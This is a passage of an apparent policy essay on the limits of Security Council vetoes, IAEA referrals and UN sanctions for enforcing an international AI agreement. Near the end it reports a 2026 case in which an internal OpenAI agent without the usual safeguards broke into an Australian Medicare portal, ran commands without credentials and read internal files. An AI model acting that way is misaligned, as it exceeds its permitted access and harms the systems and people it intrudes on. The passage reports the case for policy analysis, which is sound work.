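The 33 proposals are about one in six of the 202, but the count depends on some judgement calls. It includes a 2009 proposal on Georgia that would only have extended a UN observer mission by two weeks, and two from 1960 about an American bomber that the Soviet Union had shot down. Without those three, the total is 30. The count leaves out seven drafts that Britain vetoed on Southern Rhodesia. The territory was legally still a British colony, and most of the drafts set out how Britain should handle it. Adding all seven gives 40, so the share is somewhere between 15% and 20%. The 33 proposals came from only about 18 disputes.

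Permanent members have protected their allies more often than themselves. The United States vetoed 51 proposals about Israel and its conflicts with its neighbours. Russia vetoed 18 on the Syrian civil war, ten of them jointly with China, according to Sievers and Daws in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*. Together these are 69 proposals, about a third of the 202 vetoed. The full figure for allies must be higher, since the 69 exclude cases such as the Soviet vetoes on behalf of India in 1971.

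These numbers can't show how likely an accused permanent member is to use its veto, because that would require knowing the total number of drafts about permanent members. The table omits every draft that sponsors dropped after a private warning and every draft that failed for lack of votes, including Russia's in November 2022. It also has mistakes, such as showing the United States abstaining on its own Suez draft.

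China's zero may mean only that no draft about its own conduct ever had enough votes to pass, which left it nothing to veto. It has cast vetoes alone over matters it regards as sovereign. The UK government paper describes two such vetoes. In January 1997 China blocked UN military observers for Guatemala, which had let Taiwan take part in the signing of a peace agreement. In 1999 it ended a UN mission in Macedonia, which had recognised Taiwan. If China was willing to use its veto over Taiwan's diplomatic contacts, it would surely veto penalties for its own data centres.

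Russia would probably join a Chinese veto, too. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) finds that China cast all 15 of its vetoes from 2007 to the end of 2025 jointly with Russia. The two countries have since vetoed at least two more drafts together, both related to Iran. The first, in April 2026, was about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, according to UN News' *Security Council* (2026).

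The second veto, on 17 September, should worry anyone designing an inspectorate. It blocked a draft that would have extended the mandate of a panel of experts monitoring the UN sanctions on Iran. The American representative said that Russia and China were trying to block panels whose reports might implicate Council members themselves, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). Britain accused Russia of taking Iranian-designed drones for its war in Ukraine. Russia said the draft had no legal basis because it considers the sanctions expired. If the American and British accusations are right, a state can also hide its own conduct with a veto that appears to help an ally, and the figure of 33 is too low.

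Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that the General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October. The Assembly cannot restore a Council panel, so an AI agency's inspectors should get their mandate from the agreement itself and never need the Council to renew it.

### The voting rule and the balance of power

Defenders of the veto can fairly argue that it only reflects a balance of power that would exist without it, so these cases prove less than critics think. Russia would not have left Ukraine in 2022 even if it had had no veto and the draft resolution had passed 11 to 1, because nobody was going to fight a nuclear-armed state to enforce it. The Soviet Union stayed in Hungary because it was strong, while Britain left Suez because it was short of money, even though it also had a veto.

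China, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States stated in 1945 that permanent members could not be expected "to assume the obligation to act in so serious a matter" on a decision they had not agreed to. According to Security Council Report, the veto was also meant to keep the strongest states committed to the UN, after the League of Nations had faltered without the United States. When smaller countries objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his copy of the draft in front of them.

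The argument is convincing about force, and it is probably right that a determined great power would defy a hostile resolution, at least at first. But Suez shows that other states can coerce a nuclear-armed permanent member economically. A Council decision would make a difference here because it would change what third countries had to do, even if the accused state ignored it.

India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which abstained in February 2022, broke no Charter obligation by continuing to trade with Russia. If the Council had been able to order sanctions, Article 25 would have required all three to comply. Article 103, under which Charter obligations prevail over other treaties, would have stopped them from using a trade agreement as an excuse. Their banks and shipping companies would have faced legal problems under domestic law as well as American law.

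A binding order also spreads the cost among suppliers. A government that stops selling to a large customer loses income and achieves little if a competitor takes over the contract. If every supplier has to stop at once, no competitor can take over. This matters a great deal for oil, which dozens of countries export. It may matter less for AI, because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and a handful of governments could cut off most of the supply of top-end chips on their own. But those governments would still face retaliation, and a Council order would let them say they had no choice.

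Legitimacy is harder to assess. In October 1986, Spain's representative told the Council that the integrity of international law and the UN's ability to keep the peace were both at stake over Nicaragua, according to the UN record of the meeting. The United States still cast its veto. A General Assembly majority of 141 did not persuade Russia either. Council backing would presumably carry more weight with undecided governments, but no one can measure how much, because the Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member.

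States also sometimes break Council sanctions, so even a binding vote may have limited effect. In September 2026, Britain accused Russia of helping Iran and North Korea evade sanctions, although Russia had itself voted for those on North Korea. China might treat an order against the United States as a chance to enforce the rules but dismiss an order against itself.

The veto and the balance of power are separate obstacles. The balance of power is the main reason an accused great power might not obey, and the veto is why other countries have no duty to pressure it. Removing the veto would not change the balance of power, but it could make a violation more damaging to the violator by bringing in countries that would otherwise stay neutral.

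The effect of outside pressure depends on what the accused state needs from abroad. No country today has as much leverage over the United States as Washington had over Britain in 1956. American AI companies rely on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines, but Taiwan and the Netherlands rely on the United States for their defence and would be very reluctant to use that leverage. China is more exposed, and the United States is the country best placed to exploit this.

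The founders' argument does apply to AI in one respect. A great power that cannot block a penalty may refuse to join an agreement, or may leave it. The United States withdrew from the World Court's general jurisdiction while it was losing to Nicaragua. It could leave an AI agreement just as easily, and inspectors would then lose their right to enter the data centre in Texas.

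## What referral achieves against states without a veto

Supporters of referral can reply that the veto protects only five governments. An AI agreement would have to bind many others, and if the Security Council could make them comply, referral would be useful even if it never worked against the United States or China. The IAEA has been referring cases to the Council since 1991, so its record is the best available test of this argument.

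### The IAEA's referrals

The IAEA's Board has reported six states to the Council, two of them twice. The table leaves out follow-up resolutions on the same cases.

| State | Reported | What the Council did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | July 1991 | Condemned Iraq the next month; sanctions were already in force | Inspectors dismantled the weapons programme |
| Romania | June 1992 | Nothing | The new government had itself disclosed the old regime's experiments |
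| North Korea | April 1993, February 2003 | Asked it in 1993 to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty; imposed no sanctions until it tested a bomb in October 2006 | North Korea has nuclear weapons |
| Libya | March 2004 | Welcomed Libya's decision to disarm | Libya gave up its programme |
| Iran | February 2006, September 2026 | Imposed four rounds of sanctions from 2006 to 2010; none after the second report | A deal in 2015 limited the programme for a few years |
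| Syria | June 2011 | Discussed the case in private and took no action | Israel had already bombed the suspected reactor in 2007 |

Three of these cases were easy. Romania and Libya had already changed course when the Board reported them to the Council, and it did so only for information. Iraq had just lost a war and was under the harshest sanctions the Council had ever imposed. North Korea, Syria and Iran resisted, and the Council did not get a lasting solution in any of those three cases.

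A list of referrals can understate the system's effect, because it leaves out any government that complied for fear of being referred. Only four countries besides the five permanent members have nuclear weapons: India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. That is fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. Fear of the Council may be part of the explanation, but so are American security guarantees and the cost of a bomb, and many governments never wanted one.

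### Iran's first referral

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Inspectors visited Natanz the following February. Britain, France and Germany then negotiated with Iran for two years, during which Iran suspended most of its enrichment work and the Board held off reporting Iran to the Security Council. The talks broke down in August 2005, when Iran restarted uranium conversion, the step before enrichment.

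The later steps followed more quickly. NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sets out the sequence from the Board's finding onwards.

| Step | Date | Months since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Exiles reveal the plants | August 2002 | |
| The Board finds non-compliance | September 2005 | 37 |
| The Board reports Iran to the Council | February 2006 | 4 |
| The Council demands that Iran stop enriching | July 2006 | 6 |
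| The Council imposes sanctions | December 2006 | 5 |

Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and voted for all four rounds of sanctions. The first round restricted sensitive nuclear trade and froze some assets, and the later ones added limits on arms and finance. Iran kept building centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), going from a few hundred in 2006 to about 19,000 by 2013.

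In 2015 Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and give up nearly all its enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions. It is hard to say how much of this the Council achieved. As NIAC points out, Iran's economic isolation went well beyond the UN measures, because the United States also threatened foreign companies that did business with Iran. The European Union stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012. The Council's resolutions probably made it easier for other governments to go along with this pressure, but they didn't require anyone to stop buying oil.

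The United States left the deal in May 2018, while the IAEA was still confirming that Iran was complying. About a year later, Iran began to exceed its limits.

### Iran's second referral

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in breach of its obligations, this time for failing to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in, as The Korea Times' *US, allies push IAEA to report Iran to UN Security Council* recounts. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites ever since. (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding of non-compliance to June 2026, when the Board passed another resolution about access, so there may have been two findings.)

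The Board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, on 9 September 2026 to report Iran to the Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The Times of Israel's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council for nuclear ‘non-compliance’* adds that the remaining member didn't vote because it had not paid its dues.

Anyone copying this procedure should know that the IAEA's Board can report a state by a majority of the members present and voting. Article VI.E of the IAEA's Statute requires two-thirds for the budget, but not for most other decisions. Abstentions do not count as votes, so 14 of the 26 votes cast would have been enough to report Iran, and the resolution got 23. In 2011 the Board reported Syria with only 17 votes, fewer than half its 35 members. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, wrongly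 claims that a resolution needs two-thirds of all members, which would be 24 votes. The mistake may come from the quorum, which is two-thirds of the Board.

So the Board could still refer the case to the Security Council over Russian and Chinese objections. The Council met the next day to discuss its existing sanctions on Iran, not the referral, and China voted against holding the meeting. A week later Russia and China vetoed the panel of experts. The Council discussed the referral in late October, and Russia rejected the meeting as unlawful, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. By early December the Council had apparently adopted nothing in response to the referral.

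Iran had also not let the inspectors back in. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at Bushehr, an undamaged power station. Before the strikes Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further, and the IAEA still can't establish where that uranium is. *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes the agency's conclusion, in a 13 November report, that it cannot rule out diversion. Iran's president says his country would accept verification, but only as part of a wider diplomatic settlement.

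Iran's foreign ministry reasonably asked why Western governments needed another referral if, as they claim, the old UN sanctions are back in force. (Those sanctions returned in September 2025 through the snapback clause of the 2015 deal, which Russia and China say the Europeans had no right to use.) FDD answers that the vote sent a political message that Iran must meet its commitments despite the strikes and the continuing war. Perhaps it did, but Iran had already ignored several such messages.

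The bombing of June 2025 could also make future inspections harder. The Board's finding of non-compliance did not authorise the attack, and Israel had its own reasons for it. But the strikes came a day after the finding, and other governments may decide that admitting inspectors is dangerous. NIAC argues that the strikes deepened Iran's doubts about the security benefits of cooperating. A country with a disputed data centre could have the same doubts.

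### Too slow for a training run

The IAEA and the Council took 52 months to get from the exiles' disclosure to the first sanctions on Iran. Training a frontier model takes much less time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model and one of the few large ones whose developer published the details, needed about 31 million chip-hours on up to 16,384 chips. That is about 78 days if all the chips ran without a break. Newer runs may be longer or shorter, depending on how many chips a company buys and how much training it wants.

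If such a run takes roughly 78 days, a developer could have finished four, one after another, between the Board's report of February 2006 and the sanctions of that December, including two before the Council demanded a halt. In the second Iranian case, it could have finished five between the finding of June 2025 and the report to the Council.

Much of the delay was deliberate, since European governments wanted time to negotiate. The Council can move quickly when its members agree. It imposed a trade embargo on Iraq four days after the invasion of Kuwait in 1990, and sanctions on North Korea five days after the nuclear test of 2006. But in both cases it was responding to something that had already happened and that nobody could dispute. Inspectors who report a training run in progress are asking the Council to act just as quickly based on a technical calculation and a forecast.

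In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, compares nuclear weapons and AI by their "breakout time", the time a government needs to get from a decision to a finished weapon. The 2015 nuclear deal was supposed to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb, which left time for diplomacy. Brundage thinks the most dangerous steps in AI might take months, hours or even seconds, and says nobody knows yet. He still supports an IAEA for AI, partly because he thinks computing is easier to monitor than nuclear material. But he worries that an inspectorate can establish the facts without settling what to do about a government that refuses to comply.

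A late penalty can sometimes be useful. A finished model still needs chips to run on, so a ban on selling chips to the offender could limit how widely it uses the model. But a model is a file, which is much easier to copy and carry out of the country than an enrichment plant. If the danger is in the training itself, or if the model has already leaked, sanctions a year later can only punish. An agency that wanted to stop a training run would itself need the power to order a pause.

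### North Korea

North Korea's case shows what the Council can do when all five permanent members agree, and that its actions may still change little. The case began in 1992, when IAEA inspectors found that the country's account of its plutonium did not match their samples. North Korea refused their request to visit two more sites, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA Board reported the country to the Council in April.

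The Council asked North Korea to reconsider, with China and Pakistan abstaining. The United States then negotiated directly and in 1994 got a freeze on plutonium production that lasted about eight years. After the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and withdrew from the treaty. The Board reported it again in February 2003. China opposed any action, and the Council took none until North Korea tested missiles in July 2006. The first sanctions came that October, 44 months after the second report and after North Korea had tested a bomb.

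From 2006 to 2017 the Council repeatedly tightened its sanctions on North Korea, each time by a unanimous vote. The early measures covered weapons, luxury goods and named officials. The 2017 measures banned exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles, capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year and told other countries to send North Korean workers home. The 2017 measures had a large effect. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86% in 2018 and that its economy shrank by about 4%.

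North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests over those years, and in 2017 it tested missiles that might reach the American mainland. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads. Some of the money for these weapons seems to have come from theft. In early 2024 the Council's panel of experts reported that it was investigating 58 suspected North Korean cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies, together worth about $3 billion.

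Without sanctions North Korea might have built more weapons, or built them sooner. But it already had the bomb when the serious sanctions began, and its rulers were willing to let the population bear the hardship. North Korea could also mine its own uranium, whereas an AI developer under sanctions would need a continuing supply of new chips from abroad to keep up with its competitors.

In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored the sanctions on North Korea. China abstained and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Russia had by then begun buying North Korean weapons. In the panel's last days, the experts told the Council that debris from a January missile strike on the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon. The veto ended the panel's reporting on violations but left the sanctions in force, because they have no end date.

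### Friends with a veto

Permanent members have used the veto more often for their allies than for themselves. Their willingness to protect a state depends heavily on relations at the time, as the two referrals of Iran show. Russia and China helped send Iran to the Council in 2006 but opposed the second referral in 2026, even though inspectors knew far less about Iran's uranium by then.

Russia and China explain the change in legal terms. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, told the Council that its consideration of the Iranian nuclear issue had ended in October 2025, when the resolution endorsing the 2015 deal expired, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*. Both governments also blame the crisis on the American withdrawal from the deal and the American strikes, and they are partly right. Western governments see a simpler motive in Russia's arms trade with Iran. The American ambassador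 Tammy Bruce accused Russia of repeatedly acquiring ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying it with attack helicopters in January 2026, VOA reported.

A friendly permanent member can veto new sanctions and also obstruct the bodies that oversee existing ones. The Council's committee on Iran has not met since it was revived in September 2025, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*. It has no chair because the members can't agree on one. China and Russia also turned down eight candidates for the panel of experts before vetoing the panel itself, diplomats told The National. The dispute spread to the Council's other committees, and The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026) describes how each month's Council president had to handle their urgent business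 as caretaker.

The Council's sanctions committees normally decide by consensus, so any of the fifteen members can delay an appointment. A drafter who relies on the Council to run AI sanctions would have to expect such delays even after the Council has voted to impose them.

Britain maintains that the sanctions on Iran still bind every UN member. In her statement to the General Assembly, *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts’ mandate*, British ambassador MacIntosh conceded that the Council's work on Iran would be harder without the panel. The United States has proposed a panel outside the UN, according to The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Eleven governments already run one for North Korea. Such a panel can publish evidence, but Russia and China have no duty to answer its questions.

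This weakens the reply a good deal. Referral can discipline a state that has neither a veto nor a protector with a veto. Iran was such a state in 2006 but no longer was in 2026. A government planning to break an AI agreement could improve its chances of escaping discipline by first making itself useful to the United States, Russia or China.

### How often UN sanctions work

Iran and North Korea were unusually determined, so their cases may understate how well UN sanctions usually work. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, an international group of scholars and officials, studied 23 UN sanctions regimes since 1991. It divided them into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the Council substantially changed the measures or their aim. Its main results appear in *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), edited by Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho.

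For each episode, the researchers asked whether the sanctions had coerced the target, constrained it or sent a signal. Sanctions coerce if the target changes its behaviour. They constrain if they make the behaviour harder or more expensive, for instance by cutting off money or equipment. They signal if they mark the target as having broken a norm. The researchers scored the outcome on a five-point scale and separately judged how much the UN sanctions had contributed to it. They counted an episode as a success only if the outcome was good and the sanctions had played a real part.

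By this test, UN sanctions coerced their targets in about 10% of episodes, constrained them in about 28%, and sent an effective signal in about 27%.

These rates depend heavily on judgement, since nobody can observe what the target would have done without sanctions. Governments usually add their own sanctions, peacekeepers or mediators to the UN sanctions, and the researchers had to decide how much each contributed. Most of the episodes concerned civil wars, and few concerned nuclear weapons. The results also leave out any government that gave in to a threat of sanctions before the Council voted.

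Later work gives no reason to raise the estimates. The Global Sanctions Data Base, which Gabriel Felbermayr and colleagues presented in 2020, covers sanctions by individual governments as well as by the UN. In its data, the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. Its rates are not comparable with the Consortium's because it uses a different test of success.

The middle figure is probably the most relevant to AI. A government that has decided to build a dangerous model is unlikely to change its mind because the Council disapproves, but it might be unable to get the chips. The supply of advanced chips has a narrower choke point than the guns and diamonds in the Consortium's civil wars did, so a chip embargo on a small country might do better than 28%. But smugglers already move AI chips across borders, and a country can sometimes rent computing abroad instead of importing chips.

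### The five states outside the nuclear rules

Even if referral had always worked against Iran and North Korea, that would not show that it could restrain a great power. The IAEA has never had to refer one, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five permanent members from two rules that bind every other party: a ban on making nuclear weapons (Article II) and a duty to accept inspections that verify compliance (Article III). The five are exempt because only they had exploded a nuclear device before the treaty's cut-off date of 1 January 1967.

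The five recognised nuclear-weapon states make no such promise. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty commits them to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and no inspector checks their progress. Under their voluntary inspection agreements, the IAEA chooses which of the offered sites to visit, and it has the money and reason to visit only a few. The American agreement excludes activities with "direct national security significance", and the United States decides which activities qualify.

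What Iran did would not be a violation if the United States did it, so an inspector could not report it as one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board of Governors has never reported any of the five permanent members to the Security Council, but this doesn't show that they behaved well or that the Board was afraid of them.

If an AI agreement copied the nuclear exemption along with the rest of the IAEA's system, the United States could exempt the hypothetical data centre in Texas from inspection by calling it a matter of national security, and the inspectors would have nothing to report.

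### How much frontier AI this covers

The United States and China had about 90% of the computing performance in the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers. Referral can therefore reach at most about a tenth of it, and part of that tenth belongs to Britain, France and Russia, which also have vetoes.

The useful share is probably smaller still. Japan, Germany and the Gulf states have close ties with the United States. If an agency reported one of them to the Council, the United States could protect it as Russia and China now protect Iran, though it might choose not to, particularly if it feared the AI model involved. A state that depends on China could count on similar help from China.

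The remaining states without a veto can't build frontier AI today. Covering them could still matter if training becomes cheaper, or if a company barred from a dangerous run at home looks for a country with plenty of electricity and few inspectors. The Council could credibly threaten such a host, as long as the company's own government also wanted the run stopped. The best case for keeping a referral clause is that it would stop companies from going abroad to evade rules that the United States and China had already agreed to follow, though it could not make either country follow them.

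### Enforcing rules only on the weak

Governments that face penalties tend to notice which governments avoid them. After the vetoes of September 2026, Iran's representative Gholamhossein Darzi accused the United States and its allies of using the Council for their own political ends. *Iran Accuses US and Allies of Politicizing UN Security Council*, from Al-Ahed News, reports that he contrasted the decades of inspections in Iran with the international support that Israel receives despite its nuclear weapons. The outlet is close to Hezbollah, the armed Lebanese movement that Iran backs.

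The complaint does not depend on Iran's honesty, although Iran has obvious reasons to change the subject and, unlike Israel, signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the two differ legally. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea non-compliant or report it to the Council. It had earlier reported Romania to the Council over about 100 milligrams of plutonium. Each decision was defensible, because South Korea had cooperated and Romania had wanted the case in the open, but a government with fewer allies could reasonably doubt that it would be treated like South Korea.

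States may refuse to join an agreement with unequal rules. India stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered the division between the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and everyone else discriminatory, and it later built a bomb. In 2017, 122 states adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, partly out of frustration that the five had not disarmed. No nuclear-armed state has joined it.

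The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has nevertheless kept nearly all its members for more than half a century, and in 1995 they agreed to extend it indefinitely. So a treaty can survive a good deal of unfairness if the weaker states get something from it. The NPT offered them help with civilian nuclear power, a promise of eventual disarmament and some assurance that their neighbours wouldn't build bombs. An AI agreement could offer access to computing or advanced models, and some protection from other countries' accidents.

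It would be hard to convince governments that this protection was worthwhile if the most likely accidents were American or Chinese. Unequal enforcement might also do more harm to an AI agreement than to the nuclear treaty, which openly exempted five states from the start. A cap that applied to every state on paper would lead governments to expect equal enforcement. If the Council punished a small country for exceeding the cap, and Washington or Beijing later vetoed the penalty for a much larger run of its own, other governments would have a good reason to stop letting inspectors in.

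## What the Council can do about companies, armed groups and individuals

The permanent members have often agreed to punish terrorists, though they seldom agree to punish a government. None of the five wants a private group to have a nuclear bomb or an AI model that can design a pathogen. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rival states can find common ground on keeping dangerous AI from "rogue actors", as they did on keeping fissile material from terrorists. In July 2023 the Secretary-General told the Council that the technical and financial barriers to using AI tools were low, even for criminals and terrorists, according to the United Nations record of the meeting. The Council might therefore support an AI agreement by acting against private groups, even if it never penalised another government.

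The Council's two main tools against companies, armed groups and individuals are to put them on a sanctions list and to order every state to pass laws against what they do.

### Sanctions lists

In October 1999 the Council adopted resolution 1267, which imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, to make them hand over Osama bin Laden. Later resolutions extended the sanctions to al-Qaida anywhere in the world and, in 2015, to the Islamic State (ISIL). The sanctions list now holds a few hundred people and organisations. Every UN member must freeze their assets, keep arms from them and refuse entry to the people on the list.

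A sanctions committee decides whom to list, and any of its fifteen members can block a listing. India tried for about ten years to list Masood Azhar, the leader of a Pakistani armed group. The committee had listed the group in 2001, but China, Pakistan's ally, blocked the attempts to list Azhar until May 2019.

At first, people on the list had no independent body to appeal to. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because he had never had a fair chance to answer the evidence. The Council created an Ombudsperson the next year. The Ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name now takes effect unless the whole committee rejects it or one member takes the question to the full Council. An AI company would have better lawyers than most people on the list, so drafters should expect similar challenges.

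The committee cannot use this list against AI offenders in general, because every person or entity on it must have some link to al-Qaida or ISIL. The Council would need a new resolution with its own criteria to list anyone else, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

### Orders to pass laws

Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted 17 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, orders every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them safe haven. It names no person or group and does not define terrorism, so each government decides who the terrorists are. This avoids arguments at the UN but has let some governments use the laws they passed to comply against political opponents. A resolution against "dangerous AI" that did not define the term would carry the same risk.

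Resolution 1540 applied this method to weapons of mass destruction. President George W. Bush proposed it in 2003, and the five permanent members discussed an American draft among themselves for months before opening the debate to the elected members, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004. It rests on Chapter VII and declares the spread of these weapons a threat to peace, so nobody has to prove that again in each case. Every state must:

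1. give no support to non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the means to deliver them;
2. pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire or use such weapons;
3. account for and guard the relevant materials, and control their movement across its borders.

The British diplomat Jennifer MacNaughtan told the Council in March 2026 that Resolution 1540 was still the only universal and legally binding instrument of its kind (*Resolution 1540 remains as important to international security today*).

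The resolution also asked states to report within six months on what they had done. By October 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent at least one report, according to the chair of the 1540 Committee (2025), the Council body that monitors how states carry out the resolution. The other eight had sent nothing in 21 years. States have filed 539 reports, but only two states sent additional information in one recent reporting period, according to a United Nations record. Thirty-nine states have written voluntary action plans. By March 2026, 157 had named an official as a contact point, according to UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office. The next full review is due in 2027.

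All these figures count paperwork. UNODA gives one that better reflects practice. Six of the eleven members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have passed export control laws, although Resolution 1540 has required all eleven to have export controls for more than two decades.

Resolution 1540 requires no sanctions or other enforcement mechanism, according to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, so a state that falls short faces no automatic penalty. The 1540 Committee can write letters, visit by invitation and match states that need help with states that offer it. Harsher measures would need a new Council decision, which a permanent member could veto. The Council's wider disputes over appointments also affect the committee. It had no chair in March 2026, so the United States gave the committee's annual briefing as that month's Council president.

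The resolution's effect is hard to judge. No armed group is known to have a nuclear weapon, but few could have built one even without the resolution. ISIL made and used mustard gas in Iraq and Syria, on territory where neither government could enforce its laws.

### What an AI version would require

Nobody appears to have published a draft Council resolution on AI modelled on Resolution 1540. *Superintelligence Strategy* contains much of what one would need, but presents it as policy for governments. It proposes restricting AI chips to legitimate users, protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and building safeguards into the models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would have its parties work to prevent development in states that don't join. A Chapter VII resolution can impose duties on those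 states, which a treaty can't do.

Resolution 1540 itself covers little of this. Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that it does not account for intangible AI technology with both civilian and military uses, which is mostly right. A drone built to carry a chemical weapon already counts as a means of delivery, but a general-purpose model that could help a chemist make the weapon does not. The resolution does cover technology that could be used to develop such weapons if it is on a state's own export control list. A government could therefore bring some model weights under the resolution by listing them, but it doesn't have to.

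An AI version could adapt the existing duties roughly as follows.

| Resolution 1540 | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| No support for non-state actors seeking the weapons | No chips, money or model weights for developers without a licence |
| Criminal laws against making or acquiring the weapons | Criminal penalties for training above the cap without a licence, stealing weights, or using a model to build weapons |
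| Accounting for materials and guarding them | A register of large chip clusters, identity checks on customers who rent them, and minimum security for the weights of frontier models |
| Border and export controls | Export licences for advanced chips, with checks on where they end up |
| Reports to a committee | The same reports, plus a prompt warning to any state whose systems an AI agent enters |

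The rules on chip clusters would be the easiest to enforce, since large clusters use a lot of electricity and few companies make the chips. Rules on model weights would be harder to enforce because no government can take weights back once a developer publishes them, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their strongest models. China could also argue that access to models helps defenders. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face told the Council in September that his company had used a Chinese model against OpenAI's agents because the model had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools, The Indian Express reported.

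China might accept a narrow text. In March its ambassador, Fu Cong, named AI among the technologies that people could misuse to spread weapons and called for global rules on these technologies, according to China Daily (2026). The United States is the bigger obstacle, because an order to 193 governments to license AI developers would look very much like the global control that Kratsios rejected in September. Sponsors could remind him that resolution 1540 was an American idea and that each state writes its own laws under it. They would have a better chance with a text confined to terrorists and criminals, and they might also have a better chance after a disaster, given how fast the Council passed resolution 1373.

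### The OpenAI agent in Australia

A text confined to terrorists and criminals would not cover the private companies that build frontier AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and their Chinese competitors, even though they are non-state actors in the ordinary sense. An incident in Australia gives some idea of what another government can do when one of these companies causes trouble.

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal system without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health body, then turned to a portal with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026), which draws on emails tabled in parliament, reports that the agent got in and retrieved public and non-public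 data. According to OpenAI, the agent ran commands on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records.

Australia learned of this very late:

| Date (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
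| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the responsible agency see the email | 84 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. His deputy, Richard Marles, had met Altman about a week before the email was sent. Albanese announced the breach in New York, where it was still 23 September, while the Security Council was holding its meeting on AI in the same city.

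Australia used only domestic remedies and direct complaints. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Albanese told Altman of his country's "extreme concern". The government set up a taskforce and ordered a forensic investigation with help from its signals intelligence agency. OpenAI apologised, and one of its executives, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee in October. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that the federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that the agent had broken no current law.

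In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. It plans a regulator that can evaluate models and fine companies, and it is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. The reporting rule may be less firm than some headlines suggested, because the text quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) asks the government only to "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a law. For now, companies decide whether to disclose these incidents.

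This case was not serious enough to take to the Security Council. Marles called its impact "relatively minor", and the agent could not have done much damage with health statistics. But suppose a later agent shut down Sydney's hospitals, and Australia wanted the Council to freeze the developer's assets.

### Companies in a state with a veto

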